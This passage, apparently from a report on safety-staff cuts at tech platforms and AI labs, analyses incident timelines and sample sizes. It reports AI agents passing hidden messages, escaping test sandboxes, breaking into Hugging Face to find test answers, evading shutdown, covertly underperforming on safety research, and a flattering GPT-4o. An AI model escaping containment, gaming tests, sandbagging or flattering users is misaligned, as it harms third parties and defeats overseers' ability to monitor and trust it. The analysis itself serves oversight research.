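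The event also shows how much incident counts depend on definitions. *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classes the event as an incident because exposing the data was itself a harm to privacy. Someone who counted only cases of known misuse would call it a hazard.

### The Instagram account-recovery flaw

In Meta's best-known failure of 2026, hackers took over Instagram accounts, including a dormant one from the Obama White House, by asking Meta's AI support tool to send password-reset links to their own email addresses. The attack looked at first like a direct result of the layoffs. News of it broke in early June, less than two weeks after 8,000 people lost their jobs, and Orosz lists it among the outcomes of the layoffs and reassignments.

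Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains the fault. The tool, which helped people locked out of their accounts, could send a password reset link on request. A bug kept a separate piece of code from checking that the email address belonged to the account. Anyone who received a link could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

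Meta notified at least 20,225 people, according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. The number of victims may be lower. In the Nebraska letter, Meta calls its count of 37 users in the state an upper bound because some of the resets may have come from the accounts' real owners.

The dates of the breach weaken the argument that the May layoffs were to blame. Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached* cites a notice that Meta filed in Maine for when the breach began and when it was discovered.

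| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | NPR reports that Meta plans to automate most reviews of product risks |
| October 2025 | Meta lays off staff who review products for privacy and other risks |
| March 2026 | Meta launches its AI support assistant widely and starts offering it to some users who can't log in |
| 17 April 2026 | The breach begins |
| 20 May 2026 | Meta lays off about 8,000 people |
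| 31 May 2026 | Meta discovers the breach and disables the tool |
| 5 June 2026 | Meta notifies state authorities |

The breach began 33 days before the layoffs, so the layoffs can't have caused the bug or the first attacks. They could only have affected what happened afterwards, above all how long Meta took to notice the breach.

Meta took 44 days to discover the breach, and only the last 11 came after the layoffs. If the hackers had taken over accounts at a steady pace, they would have taken about 5,000, a quarter of the total, in those 11 days. The real share could be much larger, because SecurityWeek reports that some of the hackers shared videos and instructions, which may have led to more attacks as word spread. Even then, the layoffs would be to blame only if a full staff would have caught the breach sooner, and the full staff had already missed it for almost five weeks. Meta could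 clarify the layoffs' effect by publishing how many accounts were taken over each day and what alerted it to the breach.

Fear and reassignment may have affected Meta's staff before anyone lost a job. Reuters first reported in March that Meta was planning large layoffs. *Exclusive-Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (Paul, 2026) describes employees openly criticising executives for saying nothing about the layoffs for more than a month. *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* (Orosz, 2026) dates the upheaval among engineers to around April. Meta's engineers could have behaved differently before the layoffs, like the Norwegian hospital staff whose sickness absence changed in the quarter before a cut. But nobody has shown that the people responsible for account recovery were among those distracted or moved.

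A cut to security staff before 17 April would matter more than any other decision. Meta's letter does not mention staffing, and the press coverage gives no date for any cut to the teams that secured Instagram accounts. The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) describes frequent layoffs since early 2025, so Meta may have lost security staff before 17 April, but this is a guess.

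Changes to Meta's product-risk reviews fit the timing of the breach better. Before 2025, employees assessed whether a new feature might harm users, and others had to sign off before it could launch. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, thought some automation could help but warned that if Meta pushed it too far, "the quality of review and the outcomes are going to suffer" (Fortune, 2025). Meta laid off risk reviewers in October 2025, about six months before the breach and early enough to have affected the launch of the support tool.

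A careful reviewer, an ordinary automated test, or a security engineer who had never worked in risk review could have found the flaw by asking the tool to send a link to the wrong address. To blame the loss of reviewers, an investigator would need to know whether the tool went through the new automated process and whether reviewers under the old process used to try such things, but Meta has published neither.

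Replacing customer support workers with AI may have made the damage worse, even if it didn't create the bug. A worker using the same faulty code could also have sent a link to a stranger. But a person might have become suspicious after many requests to send links to unfamiliar addresses, and could have handled only a limited number a day. Meta advertised that its assistant typically replied in under five seconds, at any hour. An attacker who found the weakness could therefore exploit it repeatedly, which is the danger of common-mode error that Sagan described.

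Meta disabled the tool and cancelled outstanding reset links on the day it identified the attacks, then required a security check on the affected accounts, although some users reported that hacks continued into that week. Eleven days after the layoffs, Meta evidently still had enough people to contain a serious breach. The failure was in testing and detection, and most of it happened before anyone left in May.

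The significance of the breach also depends on the total number of hacked accounts. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) claims that new account hacks fell by more than 30 percent in a year, and that the success rate for recovering a hacked account in the United States and Canada rose by more than 30 percent. Meta didn't publish the number of hacks behind those percentages, so outsiders can't tell whether 20,000 more would cancel the improvement or barely affect it.

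### TikTok's cuts and its removal figures

TikTok has also cut reviewers in favour of software, but has disclosed less about the results. In 2025 it planned to close a trust and safety team of about 150 people in Berlin, whose members went on strike. It also put more than 400 jobs in London at risk, and said it would move some of the British work to other European offices and outside contractors and use more AI. It laid off more trust and safety staff in July 2026.

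British unions argued that the London cuts would expose users, many of them children, to more harmful material. The Communication Workers Union also objected to the timing, because TikTok announced the cuts shortly before staff were due to vote on union recognition. The vote could explain the timing, but it is irrelevant to whether the software works. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, asked TikTok for evidence that users would remain safe. She later complained that the company had offered no credible data for its claim that moderation would improve.

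TikTok usually defends itself by saying that automation takes down more than 85 percent of the videos removed for breaking its rules, and that the company finds about 99 percent of removed videos before anyone reports them. Both percentages cover only removed videos, so they exclude harmful videos that neither the software nor a user caught.

The 99 percent figure can improve when a company gets worse at handling complaints. Suppose software removes 9,900 videos and staff remove another 100 after users report them. TikTok has then found 99 percent of the removed videos itself. If it lays off half of the staff who handle reports, and the remaining staff remove only 50 videos, the figure rises to 99.5 percent even though 50 more harmful videos stay up.

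TikTok removed about 211 million videos in the first three months of 2025, up from about 153 million in the previous quarter. As with YouTube's removals in 2020, the rise alone doesn't show whether users were safer. Outsiders could judge that only if TikTok published prevalence, as Meta does.

Regulators have criticised TikTok for a lack of openness, which affects how far its figures can be trusted. The British regulator Ofcom fined it £1.875 million in 2024 for providing inaccurate information about its parental controls. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data. Neither case was about the effects of staff cuts, and the Ofcom fine came before the cuts in London and Berlin.

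With better access to data, researchers would probably learn more from TikTok's cuts in Berlin than from those in London. TikTok can send English-language videos to reviewers in many countries, so losing one office might make little difference, but it has fewer places to find people who know German slang and politics. Researchers could compare how views of German-language videos changed after the Berlin cuts with how views changed for videos in a language whose reviewers TikTok had kept.

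## AI labs that dissolved or moved safety teams

Meta and TikTok laid off reviewers, but OpenAI has mostly moved its safety staff between teams. It dissolved three teams between May 2024 and February 2026, merged safety into research in July 2026 and, according to the Financial Times, broke up its preparedness team at the end of that month. Also in July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and some commentators connected the break-in with the reorganisations. Whether they are right depends on who left, what work stopped, and whether the reorganisations came before the break-in.

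### Who left OpenAI and who changed teams

| Date | Change | Who left OpenAI | Who stayed and moved | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment dissolved | Both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Some of the remaining researchers | The programme ended, but some similar projects continued in other teams |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness dissolved | Its leader, Miles Brundage | The rest of the team | Economic research went to the chief economist and some projects to Mission Alignment |
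| February 2026 | Mission Alignment disbanded | Nobody at the time | Seven employees and the leader, Joshua Achiam, who left by August | The company's mission no longer had a team of its own |
| July 2026 | Safety merged into research | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems | The safety teams, which now report to a research executive | No reported stop |
| End of July 2026 | Preparedness disbanded, according to the Financial Times (OpenAI denies it) | Apparently nobody | Its head, Dylan Scandinaro | Separate leaders took charge of each type of risk |

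OpenAI created its Superalignment team in 2023 to find ways to control AI far more capable than people. It promised the team a fifth of the company's computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Fortune later reported that the team never received that share. If so, part of the cut came before anyone left and would not appear in staff counts.

The largest known loss of staff came in the months around the team's end. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 30 people had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work. About 16 remained by August 2024. Kokotajlo described the departures as people "individually giving up", which is closer to Hirschman's exit than to a layoff.

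His figure is one critic's estimate, made four months after he quit. It leaves out the people who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing models, and anyone the company has hired since. It shows that a particular kind of expertise shrank in 2024, but not that OpenAI had fewer safety staff in 2026.

Team names can also be misleading. The Next Web calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, but Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's job as promoting OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, which is very different from testing or containing models. Counting both teams as equal losses would overstate what OpenAI gave up in February 2026.

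The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team is mainly about whether several specialists with the same boss still count as a team. OpenAI told The Next Web that it still had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. He stayed at the company to study AI that improves itself.

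Jain had become interim head of safety systems in July, when Heidecke left, and Scandinaro had joined OpenAI only in February. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* also reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July and that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had left by August. Even if OpenAI kept nearly all of its safety staff that summer, it may have lost many of the people who knew how the work fitted together.

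### What happened first

The next table puts the team changes and the incidents in order, by when they happened rather than when the public heard of them.

| Month | Safety teams | Incidents and responses |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | | OpenAI releases and withdraws a flattering version of GPT-4o |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment disbanded | |
| May 2026 | | AI agents in training exchange unauthorised messages and reach the internet |
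| June 2026 | | An alert leads to an investigation, but staff let the test continue; another agent bypasses restrictions on an Australian government site |
| July 2026 | Safety merged into research; reported end of Preparedness | Agents break into Hugging Face; OpenAI finds out about a week later |
| August 2026 | | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks |
| September 2026 | | A model gets around its internet restrictions and the automatic shutdown fails; second pause |
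| October 2026 | Three safety researchers fired | |
| November 2026 | | OpenAI publishes new controls |

The Preparedness change can't have caused the Hugging Face break-in, which took place more than two weeks earlier. The merger of safety into research is harder to rule out as a cause, because it happened in the same month as the break-in. But the agents had been evading their restrictions since May, so the merger could have affected only the later stages, such as how quickly OpenAI noticed.

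The June incident came before the summer's reorganisations, but dating it by the headlines would place it after them. OpenAI told the Australian authorities about it only in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

The 2024 departures are the only staff losses that came before all of these incidents, so only they could explain the whole series. They are also the hardest to connect to any one failure. Reason's theory allows for a two-year delay, but applying it here would require identifying a safeguard that the departed researchers had maintained and that later lapsed.

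### The flattering model

OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o after two of the teams had gone. The update combined several changes that had each looked useful on its own. One rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. Together, the changes weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery.

OpenAI's safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none of its pre-launch tests measured flattery. Staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time. Some researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but the company had not made their work part of the launch checks.

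Losing AGI safety researchers might have slowed work on controlling existing models. Goldman points out that some of the best methods for this came from people who were trying to make future models safe. But the company still had staff who knew about the problem. They lacked a test that could delay the launch, and when expert testers sensed something wrong, managers gave more weight to the good scores.

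OpenAI afterwards added tests for flattery and promised to block a launch if a model behaved badly, even when the other figures looked good. It could make these changes without bringing back either team, which suggests that the problem was the launch procedure more than the number of researchers.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit security flaws. The company ran the test with weaker safeguards than its released products have, to see the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found ways to leave each other messages and get onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to the test.

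The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that staff had several chances to stop the incident. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, the security team removed their access and rebuilt the service. The leaders handling that response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

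Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents entered Hugging Face's systems four days later. They also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring detected them on 19 July, 54 days after they first reached the internet and after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed a break-in.

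A simple shortage of people doesn't seem to explain any of these failures. Staff saw the behaviour in May and investigated it in June, but the people who understood it and the people who could act on it were in different places. Similarly, nobody consulted the experienced engineers in California before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

A staff shortage could still have contributed. Someone with too many alerts to handle is more likely to decide that one of them can wait, and a colleague who had since left might have recognised the danger. OpenAI could check this by comparing how many alerts each responder handled in June with the number a year earlier, and by finding out whether the team that noticed the messages in May was still together in July.

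Critics of the later reorganisation worry that no single group now sees all the severe risks together. A central team can help connect warnings, but only if they reach it. OpenAI still had such a team, Preparedness, from May to July, and it didn't prevent the break-in. Its main job was to assess what models could do, not to watch every training run, and it might not have heard about the messages either.

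Some of the trouble also came from the test itself. Of its 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those tasks made up 93 percent of the ones that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Checking beforehand whether each task was solvable might have removed much of the reason to cheat, but this work is slow and unglamorous, and a busy team could easily put it off. The team also couldn't simply have deleted every unsolved task, because a test needs some very hard ones to measure progress.

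### The escape that came after the reorganisation

On 20 September a research model found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and used it to contact an outside chatbot for help with a question. This time the reorganisations had come before the incident. TechSpot reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it manually.

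Detection time had fallen from weeks to minutes since the summer, and the harm was much smaller than in July, but the response was slow. Perhaps the person who acknowledged the alert assumed that the software would do the rest. Rasmussen's account predicts this kind of reliance on a backup. A larger team might have had someone free to check, but nothing published about the event links the delay to staffing.

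OpenAI had already slowed down once. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. The September pause went further, covering training, testing and any use of OpenAI's most capable models with tools. A week after the escape, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to document the safety of a major training run before continuing it.

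OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* never formally gave the preparedness team the authority to hold back a dangerous model, although The Next Web argued that the team used to have it. Under the framework, a group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. The August slowdown therefore doesn't prove that the reorganisation was harmless, because those leaders still need somebody to tell them what a model can do. The evidence about Astra may have come from work that began before the reorganisation.

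OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes its safeguards for each stage from training to release. Training now takes place offline, and software halts the work if it detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If that had worked in September, it would have cut the last two and a half hours of the escape to less than a minute.

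These measures will make it harder to judge the effect of the reorganisation. If OpenAI has fewer incidents in 2027, the new controls could be the reason, rather than the changes to the teams. The pauses also reduced the time in which a model could escape. A fair comparison would divide incidents by hours of training and testing, and would separate the months before and after the November controls.

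### The argument for putting safety inside research

OpenAI defends the merger as a way to give safety staff more influence. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told employees that they would have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, similarly argued for closer links between research, safety, security and model development.

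The GPT-4o episode partly supports the case for moving safety staff into other teams. OpenAI had people studying emotional reliance, but their findings hadn't reached the launch process, and closer integration might have changed that. The Hugging Face incident also supports the case, because a safety specialist working inside the training team could have understood the messages in May and known whom to tell.

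Critics reply that a safety team inside research has less independence, and so less power to delay a launch. Their best example is also GPT-4o, which the company launched despite doubts from testers who were very close to the product. Leike made the same complaint when he left in 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was leading a separate team, so separation evidently hadn't given him enough power either.

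Safety staff's authority to stop work may matter more than whom they report to. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two occasions when the company accepted a delay. In February it threw away three days of training on a new model after staff saw signs of cheating, and in April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month so that teams could fix them. Both accounts come from the company, and neither includes how often it overruled such requests. Still, a list of occasions when safety staff delayed work is better evidence of their influence than an organisation chart.

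In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", while they accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers said others would now be afraid to raise concerns, and OpenAI defended its decision in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

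Even a justified dismissal can frighten colleagues who don't know or believe the reasons. Three people are a small part of a large company, but their dismissal could discourage many more from speaking up. However, the survey by Rho and colleagues found no significant link between job insecurity and speaking up. OpenAI could check for this effect by comparing the number of safety concerns staff raised internally before and after October. If the number fell while monitoring software kept finding as many problems, staff have probably become quieter.

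### Grok and the people who had left xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offers a case in which departures did come shortly before serious harm. Around the start of January 2026, people used its chatbot Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images, which Grok then posted publicly on X. CNN reported that month that three people from xAI's already small safety team had recently announced they were leaving. At about the same time, according to CNN's source, Musk told staff at a meeting that he was unhappy with the restrictions on Grok's image generator.

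The timing fits the staffing explanation better at xAI than at OpenAI. But management may have wanted fewer restrictions, which could have led to both the departures and the abuse, and the timing fits that explanation just as well. In August 2025, months before those three people announced they were leaving, The Verge had already found that xAI's generator would make topless videos of a celebrity.

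X later blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It did this within weeks, after the safety team had shrunk, so the company still had people who could build the restriction. But it had not decided to add the restriction before releasing the feature. A full safety team might have pressed for that decision, though Twitter's safety staff pressed unsuccessfully for changes to paid verification in 2022.

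To tell the two explanations apart, an investigator would need to know when xAI loosened or rejected particular restrictions, and who objected. If the main decisions came before the resignations, the loss of staff was probably more a symptom than a cause.

### Anthropic had incidents without a cut

Anthropic had been adding people to security work when problems arose with its models. In early April 2026, its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, transferred some researchers from training to safeguards, and stopped work on most new product features.

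Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations, in cases dating back to April, even though the company had assigned extra engineers to security. The break-ins happened during tests that Anthropic had hired an outside firm to run, and somebody had left an internet connection open by mistake. Anthropic admits that its security effort overlooked evaluations, especially those that other companies ran.

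By early summer, most of the reassigned teams had met Anthropic's conditions for returning to their old jobs. Their return could be counted as a staff cut, and it might have affected what happened later in the summer, but it can't explain the earliest break-ins, which happened when the effort was only starting. At least one safety researcher had also resigned in February, but this is weak evidence that the team was shrinking, because the company was moving so many people into safety work.

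In October Anthropic disclosed another set of unintended actions by its models, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and bypassing a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that some involved American government sites, and describes the effects as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the summer's break-ins. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations.

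Anthropic published these cases as part of a plan to report on its models' behaviour more often, so its public record grew partly because it lowered its threshold for disclosure. A lab with as many minor incidents but no such plan would appear to have had none.

### Whether more safety staff find more incidents

Anthropic's searches give a rough idea of how much searching more thoroughly can raise the incident count. The first review found three incidents, and a later search of 481 million transcripts brought the total to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

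| Search | Records searched | Incidents found in all |
|---|---|---|
| Before the review | – | 0 |
| First review | 141,000 | 3 |
| Wider search | 481 million | 4 |

Anthropic's wider search covered about 3,400 times as many records and found one more incident. Anthropic had started with cybersecurity tests, where an escape was most likely, so it found most of the incidents early. More searching raises the recorded number a lot at first, then hardly at all. After that, a further rise is more likely to mean that a lab's models are actually causing more incidents.

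Anthropic was searching for models that had reached the internet from supposedly sealed tests, so a model that had permission to browse and then submitted a form it shouldn't have would not have counted. Anthropic disclosed that kind of case in October.

The number of safety staff probably didn't limit the wider search. One person reading a transcript a minute would need about 4,000 working years to read all 481 million, so software had to do nearly all of the reading. Anthropic began looking for escapes only after another company's announcement gave it a reason to. A small team with good tools and a reason to suspect a problem may find more than a large team with neither. Labs still need people to think of what to search for and to decide whether each result matters.

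Ranking OpenAI and Anthropic by how many incidents they have disclosed would be misleading, because both began looking harder and publishing more during 2026, and they ran different tests with different models. A useful comparison would search both companies' records the same way, using the same definitions, and divide each company's incident count by the number of runs in which a model could have reached a real system.

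### AI that does the safety research

Labs are also handing safety work to AI, which could let them manage with fewer researchers. The results are impressive when the problem is well defined. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten measurable faults in small models, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

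At OpenAI and Anthropic, the trouble usually started before anyone had defined the problem. In 2025 OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, so an automated researcher would have had no score to improve. Nobody at Anthropic was looking closely enough at tests run by outside firms. Automated researchers could free people to search for such gaps, but only if the lab keeps those people. If it replaces them with automated researchers, it may become very good at fixing known faults but find fewer new ones.

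Automation can also create more work for the staff who remain. Anthropic uses software to check the tasks it trains its models on, and a person must judge each warning. By spring 2026 the company was producing tasks faster than it could vet them, so problems accumulated even though it hadn't cut the reviewing staff. During the April freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks in use. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer.

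Reviewers may have dismissed correct warnings because they had too much work, or because the software raised too many false alarms for them to take it seriously. More reviewers would help if the problem was workload, but if it was false alarms, the lab would do better to improve the software. Anthropic could find out which by checking whether reviewers dismissed more correct warnings on busy days.

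A more worrying possibility is that the AI does safety work badly without saying so. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model did worse on some coding tasks when they were presented as safety research than when similar tasks were presented as work on improving AI. An earlier model showed almost no such difference. The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work, but OpenAI did not find its exact cause. The company thought an open refusal would have been reasonable for some of the tasks.

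A lab would use the same kind of model for many projects at once, so this is another case of Sagan's common-mode error. Every safety project that depended on the model could get poor results, and the lab might conclude that the ideas were bad.

OpenAI's monitoring software missed most of the poor work, but employees had noticed the model abandoning solutions that worked. A lab could check for the problem regularly by giving its AI matched tasks with and without the safety label and comparing the results. Open-ended research has no simple score, so people who could have done the work themselves would have to judge whether the AI had missed a better approach.

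## What the industrial findings predict for platforms and AI labs

The industrial studies followed nurses, assembly workers and inspectors, and nobody has repeated them with a technology firm's safety staff. They are still useful if they produce predictions that a platform or lab could prove wrong. The predictions here assume that a firm cuts at least a fifth of the people who do a particular safety job and leaves its software, rules and launch plans unchanged. The percentages are rough judgements of how likely each prediction is to hold, not study results.

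### Predictions for platforms

| Outcome | Expected change | When | Measure | Chance of holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | Longer, above all for the slowest reports | Within a month | Time from a user's report to removal, for posts that break the rules | 85% |
| Error rate | Up by roughly 15% if newcomers take over the work | Within weeks | Independent re-checks of randomly chosen decisions | 65% |
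| Prevalence of harmful content | Up by less than 10% | Within six months | Share of sampled views, labelled under fixed rules | 55% |
| Rare severe failures | More of them | Over several years | Controls with no owner, unread alerts, overdue tests | 60% |

The safest prediction is that cutting safety staff will lengthen response times, because both queueing theory and a natural experiment support it. In the natural experiment, bad edits on Wikipedia stayed up almost twice as long when its anti-vandalism bot was down. The prediction could fail at a platform whose reviewers had plenty of spare time, so a fair test would also record how busy they were before the cut.

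At the Chinese phone factory, each percentage point of weekly turnover raised failures by about 0.75 percent. If newcomers replaced a fifth of a platform's reviewers in one week, the same effect would raise a 5 percent error rate to about 5.75 percent. An outside panel could detect that by re-checking about 14,000 decisions from before the change and as many from after it. But turnover at the factory rarely went above 10 percent a week, and soldering is not much like judging a threat in a foreign language. If the platform hired nobody and gave the remaining reviewers more work, the factory results predict a much smaller rise in errors, because workload hardly affected failures there.

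The prevalence of harmful posts is harder to predict because it depends on users, rules and software as well as reviewers. The closest evidence comes from trials in which workplace inspections prevented about 3 to 10 percent of injuries. If 10 in every 10,000 views are of harmful posts, a platform would need to sample about 1.6 million views from each period it compares to detect a rise to 11. Platforms should also measure prevalence separately for children and other vulnerable users.

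Most evidence on severe failures comes from accident inquiries, which examine only organisations that had an accident. A single platform will have too few severe failures for a count to be useful, but it can count their preconditions, such as security controls without an owner. These should change soon after staff cuts. About half of Twitter's security controls had no designated owner soon after its layoffs. If a platform loses a fifth of its security staff and every control still has a competent owner three months later, it has probably avoided the severe failures that unowned controls can lead to.

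### Predictions for AI labs

| Outcome | Expected change | When | Measure | Chance of holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped or shortened tests | More | From the next launch | Share of planned tests finished before release, and hours spent on each | 75% |
| Late discovery of faults | Longer delays, and outsiders find more of the faults first | Within a year | Days from a fault's first appearance to its discovery, and who found it | 65% |
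| Severe incidents | More | Over several years | Incidents per test run or query, pooled across labs | 55% |

The prediction about tests rests on Probst's surveys and experiment, in which people under threat of layoffs took shortcuts, and on Texas City, where the refinery ignored a recommendation to use two board operators at every startup. It applies only if the lab keeps its launch dates, so a researcher should record delayed launches as well as skipped tests. If a lab used to finish 95 percent of its planned tests and now finishes 85 percent, about 140 planned tests from each period would be enough to show the drop. The researcher would need more if a rushed launch cuts many tests at once.

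The prediction that staff cuts will delay the discovery of faults rests on evidence from the Danish nurses and from Columbia, where the people who understood the damage model were in another state. The delay should grow most for faults that only one team knows how to recognise. AI labs are already slow to detect incidents, though. OpenAI took 54 days to detect agents that had reached the internet, and Anthropic took months to find its own break-ins.

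A lab can test this prediction without waiting for real faults by planting harmless ones, such as a test model that tries a forbidden connection, and counting how many its staff and software catch. To notice a fall in detection from 60 to 40 percent, it would need to plant about 95 faults before a staff cut and 95 afterwards. Knowing what share of faults it detects would also help the lab estimate how many incidents are missing from its records.

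Severe incidents are only slightly more likely than not to rise after a cut. If they rise but the lab still finishes its tests and finds planted faults as quickly as before, the cut is an unlikely cause, and more capable models are a more likely one.

These predictions don't cover reorganisations in which almost everyone stays, such as OpenAI's change to its preparedness team. The industrial studies measured the loss of people or visits, so they give no reason to expect more skipped tests after a change of managers. The Columbia and Longford gas plant accidents do suggest watching whether warnings still reach someone who can act on them.

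### Where factories are a poor guide

Injuries occur regularly in factories. In the aluminium study, 3.8 percent of workers had a recorded injury each quarter, so a plant with 1,000 workers would have about 150 injured workers a year, summed across the quarters. The work also changed little from year to year, so an hour worked in 2008 was reasonably comparable to one worked in 2010.

An AI lab's exposure to risk changes with every model. A thousand test runs of a model that can barely write an exploit carry less risk than a thousand runs of one that can break into a company. If a new model is twice as likely to escape in each run, the incident rate doubles even if staffing stays the same, and dividing incidents by the number of runs can't correct for this. Researchers would have to compare models of similar ability, or run the old and new models through the same test.

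Safety staff at labs also do different kinds of work. Someone who answers alerts or tests models before launch is fairly close to a nurse or an inspector, because harm can follow within days if nobody does the job. An alignment researcher mainly develops methods that others may use in later models. Losing alignment researchers is more like closing a company's research department, which none of the industrial studies examined. The most likely early result is that the lab adopts fewer new safeguards in the next few years, with no visible change in this year's incidents.

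Even that effect could be hard to see. Labs publish some of their safety research, so a lab that fires its researchers can still use methods its competitors publish. The competitors lose whatever the fired researchers would have published. A difference-in-differences study that used the competitors for comparison would understate the damage, because the cut would have harmed them too.

Platforms differ from factories because people attack them on purpose, and scammers may become more dangerous when they learn that safety staff have left. Harm could therefore rise faster than the factory results imply, particularly after a well-publicised layoff. Software mistakes also spread further than those of an untrained assembly worker, which damage only the devices on one line. One missing check in Instagram's recovery tool exposed accounts across the platform.

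AI labs can keep transcripts of their models' work and search them again later for incidents that nobody reported at the time, whereas an injury that nobody reported in 2009 has left little trace. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts shows that this is practical. If a lab used the same software and definition of an incident to search transcripts from before and after a staff cut, a change in detection could not distort the comparison, though the lab would still need enough incidents to compare.

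### How many incidents a test needs

Even when the true rate stays constant, the number of incidents varies from year to year by chance. If incidents happen independently, their number follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, and a count that averages 100 will usually fall between about 80 and 120. The square root of such a count has a useful property, which is that its standard deviation is about one half whatever the average. That gives a simple formula for two periods with equal exposure:

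incidents needed in the earlier period = 3.92 / (√r − 1)²

Here r is the later rate divided by the earlier one, and 3.92 is (1.96 + 0.84)² / 2. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, which gives a false alarm one time in 20 when the rate has not changed. The 0.84 gives 80 percent power, so the test detects a real change of this size four times in five.

| True rise in the incident rate | Incidents needed in the earlier period |
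|---|---|
| 10% | About 1,650 |
| 30% | About 200 |
| 50% | About 78 |
| 100% (doubling) | About 23 |
| 200% (tripling) | About 7 |

A large platform has enough outages, fraud complaints or hacked accounts to meet these numbers, but it would have difficulty separating the effect of the staff cut from everything else that changed. A single lab has too few severe incidents to meet them. Anthropic has disclosed four break-ins from its test environments. A lab with four such incidents a year would need almost six years of data on each side of a staff cut to have a good chance of detecting a doubling in the incident rate, and 50 years on each side for a 30 percent rise.

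If a safety staff cut doubled a lab's rate from four incidents a year to eight, a comparison of one year before the cut with one year after would have only about a one-in-five chance of showing a statistically significant increase. With four incidents in the first year, an exact test would require at least 13 in the second. Finding no significant increase at one lab would therefore reveal almost nothing about the cut's effect. Even a lab that averaged three severe incidents a year would have none in about 5 percent of years.

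Pooling incidents across labs helps, but a study with a comparison group would still need years of data. Six labs with four incidents each per year would have 24 a year, just enough to detect a doubling from the year before staff cuts to the year after. But all six would have to cut staff at the same time, leaving no lab for comparison. If three cut staff and three did not, each group would need about 46 incidents before the cuts, because chance variation in the comparison group adds to the uncertainty. At 12 incidents a year per group, that would take nearly four years of data on each side of the cuts.

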